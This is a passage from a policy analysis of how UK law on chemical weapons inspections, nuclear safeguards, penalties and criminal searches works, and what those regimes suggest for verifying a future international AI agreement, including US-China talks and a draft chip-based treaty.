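The figures for Schedule 3 and organic chemicals have fallen a long way, most likely because British factories have closed or make less, though the annual report gives no reason. The largest group in 2025 was the 253 organisations that reported quantities too small for an individual declaration. The British government knows who they are, but the OPCW sees their figures only as part of a national total. Most of the licensed laboratories are also supervised only by the British government, since only one organisation made a Schedule 1 declaration.

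### Firms that never come forward

The obvious weakness is that firms have to identify themselves to the government. *Section 3* of the UK Government's explanatory notes to the 2000 Act admits that the power to demand information is of limited value if the minister does not know whom to ask. Self-identification solves this problem for honest firms that know about the regulations. It does little about a firm that is secretly making nerve agent, because the threat of a fine will not persuade someone to register if they are already prepared to risk life imprisonment.

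The duty can still help officials prosecute such a firm. If they find an unregistered plant full of Schedule 2 chemicals, they can prosecute its owner for failing to report it, without proving what the chemicals were for.

It is hard to know how many firms fail to register. The department's guidance gives three examples of past prosecutions: one over a ricin plot, one for producing a chemical weapon and one for exporting without a licence. None was for failing to register. Firms may be obeying the regulations, or officials may rarely find the ones that don't. The clean inspection reports can't show which is true, because routine inspectors visit only sites that the government has declared.

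Trade figures can help to find firms that have failed to report. If another country declares that it exported 20 tonnes of a chemical to Britain and British firms report importing only 12, somebody may have failed to report the rest. The British rule that firms must report any quantity makes this comparison more useful. But many mismatches have innocent causes. A guide on the WTO's website explains that states had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export", so in 2008 the Convention's members adopted a definition of "import" for use in declarations, based on physical movement. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) has an annex on resolving discrepancies. Even when a firm has failed to report, the mismatch shows only the missing quantity, not which firm has it, and trade figures do not cover sales within Britain.

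Section 22(1) is probably the better tool. Because a notice can go to anyone, officials can require a chemical wholesaler to name its customers, and then compare those names with the register. They need reasonable cause to believe that the government needs the names for the Convention, but no evidence against any particular customer. An AI Act could let officials require the same of chip sellers and data centre owners, with or without a register of chips. The method fails if a firm makes its own ingredients or buys them through a front company. Officials would then need an informant or some other reason for suspicion before they could use a section 21 notice or apply for a search warrant.

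## A national inspectorate behind the international one: the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018

The chemical declaration system relies heavily on firms telling the truth and on a few OPCW visits a year. Civil nuclear operators face an extra set of domestic checks under the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018. Before the UK's nuclear accounts reach the IAEA, the ONR reviews them, and its inspectors visit some sites to compare the figures with the operators' records and the material there.

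### Leaving Euratom

Euratom, the European nuclear body the UK had joined in 1973, did this work until the end of 2020. British operators sent their accounts to Euratom, and its inspectors visited their sites. The UK's safeguards agreement with the IAEA also depended on Euratom. In Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill*, a minister explained that the agreement had three parties and would become ineffective once the UK left Euratom. So when the government gave notice of withdrawal in March 2017, it had to replace both the inspectorate and the agreement.

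The government signed a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in June 2018. It also needed agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, which trade in nuclear material and want assurance that buyers will use it peacefully. In section 4 of the 2018 Act, the UK Parliament required the minister to ask the European Council for an extension if any of these agreements was still unsigned 28 days before exit and nobody had arranged for the Euratom version to continue.

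The ONR had little time to prepare. Dr Golshan, who led its preparations, told MPs in October 2017 that it aimed to meet the UK's international obligations by March 2019, but warned that it could not match Euratom's standards on the first day. An MP quoted her warning in Hansard's *3rd reading* (2018) to argue for a transition period. The domestic regime did not start until 31 December 2020, which gave the ONR another 21 months.

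### What the 2018 Act changed

Section 1 of the Act inserts section 76A into the Energy Act 2013, which governs the ONR. The new section lets ministers make regulations to keep nuclear material, facilities and equipment for civil use, or to give effect to an international safeguards agreement. The regulations can cover record-keeping, information, inspection, imports and exports, and the design of facilities.

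The Act also makes the ONR responsible for enforcing these regulations and for helping the UK comply with its safeguards agreements. Ministers must consult the ONR before making regulations, unless they adopt the ONR's proposals unchanged. They can allow or require the ONR to contribute to operators' compliance costs.

A "qualifying nuclear facility" is any facility where somebody produces, uses, stores or disposes of qualifying nuclear material, which includes uranium and thorium. The definition applies whether or not the owner has a nuclear site licence, so it covers universities and small businesses as well as power stations.

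The regulations do not apply to work done for defence purposes. The exclusion depends on the activity rather than the site, so if a site does both civil and military work, the regulations still apply to its civil material.

### Designs, accounts and control plans

The detailed duties are in *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, which ministers amended in July 2026. An operator planning a new facility must send the ONR a preliminary description as soon as it decides to build. It must send the final design at least 200 days before construction starts, and the design as built at least 200 days before any nuclear material arrives. This gives inspectors time to ask for a better place to take measurements while the building is still easy to change. An AI regulator might want similar notice of a new data centre.

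Operators at first used a questionnaire inherited from Euratom. They are now moving to the IAEA's own, as ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) explains, and have three years to make the change.

The 2026 amendments also corrected a mistake over deadlines. The UK has 30 days to tell the IAEA about a change to a facility's design. The original Regulations gave the operator all 30, so an operator could report on the last day and leave the ONR no time to check the form. The government proposed cutting the operator's deadline to 15 days but settled on 23 after operators objected, according to its consultation response, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026).

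An operator divides its facility into material balance areas for accounting. In each area, it must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves and to count what is there. It sends the ONR a report of changes within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has moved. It counts its stock every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the previous count, and sends the ONR a full balance with a list of every batch. It must send a special report as soon as it believes that material may have gone missing.

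An accountancy and control plan sets out how the operator measures and tracks its material. The ONR can approve all or part of the plan, and the operator then generally needs written consent to change the approved parts. Operators must now keep their records for 30 years. Until 2026 they had to keep them for five years, which is short for material that stays radioactive for thousands of years.

The ONR can also write special rules for a particular facility, for example on where to take measurements or how often to count the stock. The original Regulations required operators to follow these rules but did not make it an offence to ignore them. The government admitted that this was an oversight. In Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), Earl Russell asked why the gap had lasted so long. The minister replied that closing it needed a statutory instrument,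 the usual form for regulations, and that the 2026 Regulations were that instrument. This does not explain why it took more than five years.

Holders can apply for a lighter regime if they have less than one "effective kilogram" of material and do not run a reactor or certain other kinds of plant. This unit adjusts the weight of the material to reflect its potential use in weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the operator multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore 400 kg of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment (400 × 0.05² = 1) or about 1.2 kg at 90 per cent. For natural uranium, it is ten tonnes.

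Schools are exempt if they hold no more than 0.01 effective kilograms of low-grade uranium or thorium, which for natural uranium is 100 kg.

### A worked material balance

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The table gives its balance for one year, in the order the Regulations require.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 1,200 |
| Received from other sites | +800 |
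| Shipped to other sites | −750 |
| Measured waste | −5 |
| Closing stock according to the accounts | 1,245 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 1,242 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

The missing 3 kg may not mean that anyone has taken material, because scales and chemical analyses are never exact. Suppose the errors in measuring the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the error on the waste is small enough to ignore. The combined standard deviation is then √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 kg. The shortfall is 1.5 times that, and measurement errors alone would produce one at least this large about one year in 15.

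A 3 kg shortfall four years in a row, 12 kg in total, would be much more worrying. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so errors in the three counts between the years cancel out. That leaves the errors from the first and last counts, four years of receipts and four years of shipments. Their combined standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 kg. Random errors would produce a 12 kg shortfall less than once in 10,000 cases.

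Theft would still be only one possible explanation. A scale that always read slightly high for incoming uranium would cause the same pattern, and so would uranium building up in the pipes. To find the cause, ONR inspectors could measure the material themselves, watch the operator calibrate its instruments and obtain duplicate samples. They could also seal containers so that nobody could open them unnoticed.

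The type of material also matters. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its rough measure of the amount needed for a bomb, so 3 kg missing from a plutonium store would be far more serious than 3 kg missing from this fuel plant.

A thief might try to hide the loss by recording larger shipments than the plant sent. But the site that receives the uranium also measures it, and its figures would not match. Reactors complicate the accounts because they use up uranium and produce plutonium, so their operators have to calculate and report these changes.

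Material accountancy works because nobody can copy uranium. An AI inspector could count chips in much the same way, but if an employee copied a model onto a drive, nothing would appear to be missing.

### Which sites the IAEA inspects

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The UK, as a nuclear-weapon state, does not have to do this, but it has offered its civil material for inspection under a voluntary-offer agreement.

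The ONR gives the IAEA a list of facilities, or parts of facilities, that contain material covered by the agreement, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. In 2025 it designated only four facilities, on two sites, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. The UK has 67 material balance areas, not counting the more than 130 small facilities under the lighter regime. The IAEA presumably prefers to spend most of its money in countries without nuclear weapons.

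The UK and the IAEA have agreed to designate one more building, a plutonium store at Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria. They plan to do this in 2028, when a new plant there is due to start repackaging and treating plutonium. Otherwise, the amount of plutonium under IAEA safeguards would fall as workers moved cans out of the existing stores.

The UK can also withdraw material from civil use. An operator needs the ONR's written consent and must give at least 14 days' notice. The ONR must publish the previous year's withdrawals, so other countries can see that the UK has withdrawn material, but they cannot stop it from doing so. A voluntary offer is a much weaker commitment than the one countries without nuclear weapons make.

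A similar offer might still be useful in an AI agreement. A government that refused to open its military computing to inspectors might agree to list its civil data centres and let an international body choose which to inspect. Inspectors would not need to visit many, since any site on the list could be chosen.

### How ONR and IAEA inspections differ

IAEA inspectors, who enter under the Acts of 1978 and 2000, check the UK's reports on behalf of other countries. ONR inspectors check whether operators are obeying British law, and they can visit civil facilities that the IAEA has not designated. They can also combine safeguards with other work, which saves the operator from receiving several teams of inspectors in turn. ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 53947* (2026) describes an inspection of a plutonium finishing line that covered the 2019 Regulations together with safety rules on operating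 instructions, maintenance and leaks.

If something is wrong, the ONR can order the operator to fix it and, as a last resort, prosecute. The IAEA has no such power over a British company and must raise the problem with the government. But the IAEA's findings carry more weight abroad than the ONR's, because the ONR, like the police who check laboratories, is a British body.

A change of sponsoring department may make the ONR look less independent. The ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) notes that the government has decided to transfer its sponsorship from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero from August 2026. The energy department also wants new nuclear power stations built quickly. That need not affect an inspector's judgment about missing uranium, but a suspicious foreign government might think it does.

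The ONR and the IAEA make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The ONR sees every operator's accounts, while the IAEA can test some of them independently. An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way, perhaps with the government's AI Security Institute in the ONR's place.

### The ONR's results in 2025

The ONR carried out 20 on-site safeguards inspections in 2025. It rated 18 green, meaning it took no formal action, and two amber, meaning it asked the operator to fix gaps in compliance. It also assessed 11 sets of documents from operators, rating nine green and two amber. The two rated amber were the only accountancy and control plans it assessed that year.

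These results are fairly reassuring, but they do not show that 90 per cent of all operators would pass. The ONR targets its inspections, so the sites it visits are not a random sample. With about 200 places to cover, it probably did not visit most of them for safeguards that year.

The IAEA made 31 inspections in the same year, more than the ONR, but all of them were at the four designated facilities, an average of nearly eight each. The IAEA told the ONR that it was satisfied with how the UK was meeting its obligations.

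The ONR does most of its checking at a desk. It reviewed every accounting report operators submitted, and sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports containing about 500,000 lines of data. The figures in these reports do not always match the records at the sites. The ONR attributes the differences to converting accounts from the British format into the one the IAEA requires, and has been helping the IAEA to understand them. The new design questionnaires will not solve this problem, because the differences are in the accounts. A new AI regime could avoid it by using a single format from the start.

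The ONR's safeguards report gives no figures for staff or total cost. Operators pay fees for much of the work. Lord Moynihan told the Lords in June 2026 that the latest changes to the Regulations would cost businesses about £200,000 to £300,000, which seems modest for an industry of this size.

The ONR's safeguards powers do not extend to the British overseas territories in Latin America and the Caribbean, although a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region requires safeguards there. The government has been working on how to introduce them. An AI Act would need to deal with overseas territories from the start if a company could avoid inspection by putting its servers in one.

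### Keeping the law up to date

Each of the Acts deals differently with changes to safeguards agreements. When the Energy Act 2013 refers to a safeguards agreement that ministers have specified, it now means the agreement "as it has effect for the time being". If the UK and the IAEA amend their agreement, the ONR's job of ensuring compliance automatically covers the new version. But operators' duties are in the 2019 Regulations, which ministers have to amend separately.

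Automatic updating does not cover the Acts of 1978 and 2000, so section 2 of the 2018 Act let ministers amend them by regulations if a new agreement with the IAEA made this necessary. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power. The 2019 Regulations amended both Acts to take account of the new agreements.

The power lasted five years from the day section 2 came into force, which was 26 October 2018 according to BAILII's *The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2018* (2018). It therefore lapsed at the end of 25 October 2023, as the published text of the Act shows no extension. The power to make safeguards regulations under section 76A has no time limit, so ministers could still amend the 2019 Regulations in 2026.

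The time limit followed a dispute about how much the Bill left to ministers. Energy Voice reported that Rebecca Long Bailey, Labour's shadow business secretary, called the Bill "effectively a blank cheque". The minister answered that the rules were too technical and detailed to put in an Act (Hansard, *Nuclear Safeguards Bill (Fifth sitting)*, 2017).

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines whether bills give ministers too much power, considered the question in its *13th Report* (2018). In the debate recorded in Hansard (2018), Lord Fox cited the committee in support of amendments that would have put a two-year limit on the Henry VIII power and on ministers' power to specify which international agreements the regime covered.

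Baroness Vere, speaking for the government, said ministers expected to respond positively to many of the committee's recommendations. But she rejected a time limit on the power to specify agreements, because the UK would want agreements with more countries and existing obligations might change. She also pointed out that both Houses would have to approve each use of the power, and that Parliament could examine any new treaty before ratification.

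The government argued that ministers could use the Henry VIII power only as a consequence of an agreement with the IAEA. It also told MPs that changing minor references in old Acts would be a poor use of parliamentary time (Hansard, *Committee Debate*, 2017). That is a good reason to let ministers update a treaty's date or title, but a weaker one for letting them widen a power of entry without a new Act, which they could do if a future agreement gave inspectors access to many more buildings. The five-year limit in the final Act looks like a compromise, since the critics got an expiry date but not the one they wanted.

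The corresponding powers for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, in section 36 of the 1996 Act and section 13 of the 1998 Act, have no expiry date. Each applies to a single treaty that Parliament already knew about, whereas section 2 of the 2018 Act covered any future safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

An expiry date made sense for replacing references to Euratom, which ministers could expect to finish within five years. It would suit an AI agreement less well, because states might need to revise the inspection rules every few years. The lapse could also cause problems for nuclear safeguards. If the UK and the IAEA replaced the 2018 agreement now, ministers could specify the new one and make regulations for the ONR to enforce, but they would probably need another Act of Parliament before IAEA inspectors could use any new rights of entry.

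## Offences, searches and destruction powers

Breaching any duty in these Acts is a criminal offence. The maximum penalty is life in prison for making a chemical weapon, but usually only a fine for obstructing inspectors who are looking for one. Because a leaking shell is dangerous regardless of who owns it, the 1996 Act also lets the government remove or destroy a suspected weapon without a conviction.

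### Maximum penalties

The table gives the maximum penalty in each Act. A dash means the Act has no specific offence of that kind. The penalties in the 1998 Act would apply only if a minister brought it into force.

| Offence | 1974 Act | 1996 Act | 1998 Act | 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the treaty bans | Life | Life | Life | – |
| Building or adapting a weapons factory | – | Life | – | – |
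| Making a false statement | – | Two years | – | Two years |
| Disclosing confidential information | – | Two years | – | Two years |
| Holding a Schedule 1 chemical for a permitted purpose without a licence | – | Fine | – | – |
| Ignoring a notice or a duty to identify oneself | – | Fine | – | Fine |
| Obstructing an international inspection | – | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Interfering with inspectors' equipment left on site | – | Fine | – | Fine |
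| Obstructing the removal of a suspected weapon | – | Fine | – | – |
| Obstructing a criminal search | – | – | – | Fine |

The 1978 Act also punishes obstruction of IAEA inspectors with a fine.

Parliament gave IAEA inspectors better protection against lies than it gave OPCW inspectors. Under the 2000 Act, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an IAEA inspector false information on an important point can go to prison for two years. The false statement offences in the 1996 Act cover only deliberate lies told to the government, for example in a licence application or in reply to a notice. A plant manager who lied to an OPCW inspector in person would probably be guilty only of obstruction.

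A chemist who keeps a Schedule 1 chemical such as sarin for genuine research, but without a licence, faces only a fine. If the chemist meant to use it as a weapon, the sentence could be life imprisonment.

### Whether a fine would deter a large company

Fines for obstruction are unlimited in the Crown Court and, since 2015, in magistrates' courts in England and Wales. But a judge has to make the fine fit the seriousness of the offence, and a very large company can afford a sum that sounds enormous. A £10 million fine would be less than four and a half hours' revenue for a company that takes in £20 billion a year.

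A fine is least likely to deter a company that is guilty of something worse. Directors who could face life in prison if inspectors found evidence of chemical weapons would be better off paying a fine to keep them out. It also seems odd that a civil servant who leaks a factory's production figures can go to prison for two years, when the factory's owner faces only a fine for turning away weapons inspectors.

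However, a company can't keep inspectors out by paying the fine, because a constable can force entry. Anyone who obstructs the constable can also go to prison for up to a month under the general law on obstructing the police. An AI inspection would depend more on the threat of punishment, because a constable can break into a server room but can't make an engineer type in a password.

The Acts also make a director, manager or similar officer guilty of a company's offence if the officer consented to it, connived in it or caused it by neglect. The officer faces the same maximum penalty as any other offender, which for obstruction is only a fine. But a court can also disqualify people from running companies if they commit an indictable offence, such as obstruction, in managing one. Many executives would probably fear disqualification more than the fine.

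The person who made the decision may not be personally liable. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal considered a similar clause in fire safety law and held that it covered only managers with real power over company policy. The assistant general manager of a London bookshop did not necessarily have that power. A junior manager who locks the gate is guilty of obstruction whether or not the clause applies, but the executive who gave the order may work abroad for a parent company. That executive might be guilty of encouraging the offence, but would have to be brought before a British court.

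Refusing entry could also damage the company's reputation, and the country's. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's annual reports record the OPCW's comments on how well sites cooperate, so the OPCW would presumably note a refusal too. Other governments might treat the refusal as evidence that the site had something to hide. The British government would have to answer for it, and would have good reason to put pressure on the company. But an innocent company might also refuse, to protect its trade secrets.

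A fine is probably enough for most chemical companies, which need the government's goodwill and can't easily hide a reactor vessel. It looks much weaker against a large company that keeps the evidence on encrypted computers.

### Criminal searches

A treaty inspection checks whether a state is keeping its promises, whereas a criminal search looks for evidence against a person or company. International inspectors need no suspicion for a routine visit, but British officials need a magistrate's warrant to search premises under section 29 of the 1996 Act. The magistrate must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit an offence under the Act on the premises, or that evidence of an offence is there.

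The warrant authorises a person acting for the Secretary of State to enter within a month, by force if necessary. That person can bring anyone who seems necessary, copy or seize documents, remove equipment, take samples and search people on the premises. Section 10 of the 1998 Act is almost identical, except that only a constable can search people.

Under section 8 of the 2000 Act, the warrant goes to an officer authorised by the ONR. The magistrate must suspect that evidence of an offence is on the premises, so suspecting that somebody may be about to commit one is not enough. The officer would be looking for evidence of offences such as lying to the ONR or failing to report nuclear research, because the 2000 Act does not ban a weapon.

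Refusing to cooperate with a chemical inspection is an offence, so it can give officials grounds for a warrant under section 29 of the 1996 Act. The warrant lets them seize evidence of any offence under the Act, including making chemical weapons. A company that turns inspectors away may therefore face a more intrusive search by officials who don't have to offer it managed access.

Only the 2000 Act expressly covers electronic information "accessible from the premises". The officer can demand a readable copy of a file that staff can open from their desks, even if the server is in another town. The Act does not specify whether this power covers files on servers abroad.

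Under the 1996 Act, officials could seize a computer as equipment. Parliament extended these seizure powers in 2003, according to the revised text of section 29, and officials can now take away a whole disk and sort through it later. That does not help if the disk is in another building. In England and Wales, a constable who joined the search could fill much of this gap with general police powers over electronic evidence.

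An inspection can lead to a criminal case, because the confidentiality rules allow disclosure for criminal investigations. But OPCW inspectors have diplomatic immunity, so they do not have to give evidence in court or hand over notes. The prosecution would probably have to rely on the British escort, who would have seen much of what the inspectors saw, or on a fresh search under section 29.

### Removing a suspected weapon

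Sections 4 to 10 of the 1996 Act treat a suspected chemical weapon as a safety problem, because someone has to make it safe even if its owner is innocent. A farmer who ploughs up an old mustard gas shell, for example, has a defence to a charge of possessing it if he can prove that he told the police or the minister as soon as he reasonably could. Such finds still happen, and the government sent the OPCW two declarations of newly found old chemical weapons covering September 2024 to June 2025.

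If officials suspect that a drum in a rented garage is a chemical weapon, the Secretary of State can serve the tenant a notice that gives the reasons and invites a reply. The tenant must keep the drum until a date set in the notice. The Secretary of State can skip the notice, which is sensible if a warning would give the tenant time to empty the drum.

Officials need the tenant's consent or a magistrate's warrant to enter the garage. The magistrate must be satisfied that there is reasonable cause to believe that the drum is there and is a chemical weapon, but does not have to suspect any particular person of a crime. Once inside, officials can make the drum safe, for example by smothering it in foam. They can take it away if this is reasonably practicable, or leave a warning beside it if not. Anyone who moves the drum before the date on the warning without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

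If officials remove the drum on 1 March 2027, the minister can't order its destruction under the Act until 2 September. During those six months, the minister must notify anyone who appears to have held the drum or to have an interest that its destruction would seriously affect. They can object in writing, and the minister must consider their objections. If the minister hasn't ordered the drum's destruction by 1 March 2028, it goes back to the person who had it. The same waiting periods apply to a drum left in the garage with a warning, but officials need consent or a new warrant to go back and destroy it.

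The six-month delay before destruction gives the owner of a suspected chemical weapon a chance to show that it is harmless. That is a long time to store a chemical weapon, but officials can make it safe at the start. The government can recover its reasonable costs from the person who had the object. An owner who did not receive the required notice can apply for compensation, but gets nothing if the court believes that the government would have destroyed the object anyway.

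### Closing a suspected factory

Under section 11, anyone who builds or adapts premises or equipment, intending them to be used to produce chemical weapons, can go to prison for life. So can a landowner who permits such work with the same intention. Sections 12 to 18 deal with the premises and equipment.

If the minister has grounds to suspect that equipment is a chemical weapons production facility, he or she can issue a notice under section 12 forbidding the holder to use, alter or part with it before a set date. No court has to approve the notice, and the Act does not limit how late the date can be. This power is the closest thing in these Acts to an order to halt an AI training run. A notice about a building tells the occupier of the suspicion but does not stop work there.

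Once the minister has reasonable cause to believe that the suspicion is correct, he or she can serve a section 13 notice requiring the occupier or holder to alter or destroy the building or equipment by a set date. For a building, destruction means demolition. The minister can order an alteration first and later replace that order with one for destruction. The minister does not have to wait six months or serve a section 12 notice first.

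Ignoring a section 13 notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and a magistrate can authorise officials to enter by force and do the work the notice required. The magistrate must be satisfied that the minister complied with section 13, which seems to include having reasonable cause to believe the building is a weapons factory. But the magistrate does not decide whether it is one, so an occupier who disputes this would probably need judicial review. If the minister has found nobody to serve with a notice after six months, officials can apply for a warrant without serving one.

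The Act uses the Convention's definition of a production facility, which covers equipment used to make chemical weapons at any time since 1946 and the building that houses it. A firm that innocently bought an old weapons factory to make paint could therefore receive a demolition notice and have to pay for the work. It would get no compensation, because the Act offers it only to people who did not receive a notice. However, the Convention allows states to convert some of these factories to peaceful use, and the OPCW checked converted British sites until 2014.

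### Consent to prosecute

Private citizens can start many kinds of prosecution in England and Wales, but the Acts of 1974, 1996 and 1998 require the Attorney General's consent to a prosecution for the banned activity itself. For the lesser offences in the 1996 Act, including obstruction, the Secretary of State must consent to prosecutions outside Scotland. The 1998 Act has no such rule for obstruction, and the 2000 Act does not require consent for any offence.

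The need for consent to prosecute stops a campaign group from taking government scientists to court over research that ministers consider defensive. But the minister who decides whether to authorise a chemical inspection also decides whether a company can be prosecuted for resisting it. A minister who never wanted inspectors at a particular site could refuse consent. The Attorney General is also a minister, but by convention makes decisions about individual prosecutions independently of the government.

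### The Crown's immunity

Many of the people who could break a weapons treaty work for the government. The 1996 and 1998 Acts bind the Crown, but it commits no crime by breaking them. The High Court can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful if someone with an interest in the matter applies. Officials do not share the Crown's immunity, so a government scientist who made nerve agent for an illegal weapons programme could go to prison for life, even though the ministry that ordered it could not be fined.

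Neither the 1974 Act nor the 2000 Act has a clause about the Crown. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless Parliament says so or clearly implies it, so these two Acts may not bind government departments. That would be strange for a ban on biological weapons, because states have run the largest known programmes. A court might decide that Parliament must have meant to bind the Crown, but an express clause would have been much safer.

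### Prosecutions so far

The known prosecutions for the banned activities have been of individuals, most of them caught with a poison or trying to buy one. In May 2010, a court sentenced Ian Davison, a white supremacist from County Durham, to ten years in prison for producing a chemical weapon and for terrorism and other offences, according to Counter Terrorism Policing. The Independent's *Neo-Nazi given 10 years for making chemical weapons* reported that he had made ricin and kept it in a jar in his kitchen for two years. A prosecutor quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Nazi zealot milkman and father sentenced* put the amount at about ten fatal doses and said Davison was the first person convicted of the chemical weapon offence.

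Mohammed Ali, a software programmer from Liverpool, was jailed for eight years in 2015 for attempting to possess a chemical weapon. He tried to buy 500 milligrams of ricin online from an undercover FBI agent and received a toy car containing a harmless powder instead. CBS News' *"Breaking Bad" fan jailed for trying to buy ricin* reports his defence that a television series had made him curious. The jury convicted him, so it either disbelieved him or did not accept curiosity as a peaceful purpose. The judge said he wanted the sentence to deter others, according to HuffPost UK's *Breaking Bad Fan Jailed Over Bid To Buy Deadly Ricin Poison*. The Law Gazette reported that Ali later failed to get permission to appeal against his conviction and sentence.

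The 1974 Act took much longer to reach a courtroom. Garden Court Chambers, a set of barristers in London, says the first charges under it were against Kuntal Patel, a graphic designer who bought the plant toxin abrin from an American dealer in 2013. She threw the package away, and nobody recovered it. The jury convicted her of acquiring a biological toxin even though the exact quantity was unknown, as Singh (2014) noted when passing sentence in *R v Kuntal Patel*. The 1974 Act makes quantity part of the test, but a graphic designer could probably not justify keeping any amount of abrin at home.

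Patel received a three-year sentence, much shorter than Ali's, although she had obtained a real poison. The jury had acquitted her of attempting to murder her mother. The judge had no sentencing guidelines to follow and gave considerable weight to her mother's abuse of her.

Prosecutors can choose which law to use in some of these cases. They used the 1996 Act for the ricin in Davison's and Ali's cases, but the 1974 Act for Axel Rudakubana, the teenager who killed three girls in Southport in 2024. The Clarke County Tribune (2024) reported that he was also accused of producing ricin, and he later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors sometimes use neither Act. Police arrested Jordan Richardson with ingredients and instructions for mustard gas, and he received a life sentence in January 2026, according to Counter Terrorism Policing (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service lists only terrorism convictions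 for him. Preparing terrorist acts also carries a maximum life sentence, so a chemical weapons charge would not have added much.

Britain seems never to have prosecuted anyone for obstructing an international inspector, and there may have been little obstruction to prosecute. All seven inspections in 2009 passed without incident, according to the Department of Energy & Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2009 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2010), and recent inspections have gone smoothly too. However, the annual reports do not list prosecutions, so they can't prove there were none.

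The UK government's *Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007) describes a 2006 inspection of a Schedule 2 site that did not have enough records to show conclusively what had happened to the chemicals it had produced. Nobody suspected that the chemicals had gone into weapons. The report mentions no prosecution, only that officials were reminding companies of their responsibilities under the Act.

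## What an inspector would have to check under an AI agreement

The British weapons and nuclear Acts mostly let the treaties define what inspectors may examine, and an AI Act would probably have to do the same. Until states agree on what inspectors should check, Parliament can't sensibly decide which rooms they may enter or what they may copy.

An agreement might require inspectors to check how many AI chips a country has, where they are, how much training has been done on them, which model a company is using, and whether there are any secret data centres. Inspectors could count chips fairly easily, but would find it much harder to establish what the chips had been used for, or to show that there were no other chips.

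### Talks between the United States and China

No international agreement appears to provide for AI inspections yet. The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, but that treaty relies on governments to report on their own compliance.

The United States and China, the two leading countries in advanced AI, have begun to discuss its risks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to meet for a dialogue by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

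On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear whether officials also held the formal talks planned for November. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

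None of these commitments gives a foreign inspector anything to check. The incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country alerts the other.

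The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that states would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or hold back AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An agreement with inspectors therefore looks unlikely soon, though a serious accident could change that. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

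### A draft treaty built around chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with detailed inspection rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers AI much smarter than people a threat to human survival. Their draft aims to stop anyone from building such AI, so it is far stricter than anything governments are discussing. But a milder agreement would need many of the same checks.

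The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations that a chip performs. It sets these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its 2024 model, V3. Nobody could train a new model of that size, but people could keep using existing ones.

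For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government would have to give the new inspectorate, called the Coalition Technical Body, access to all the code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, even if a British company were training the model in Britain. OPCW and IAEA inspectors have no comparable power, because they check what a plant is doing but do not license it.

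The draft counts computing capacity in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover some universities and small companies but very few individuals. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could easily train a small model, but would need a long time to train a banned one.

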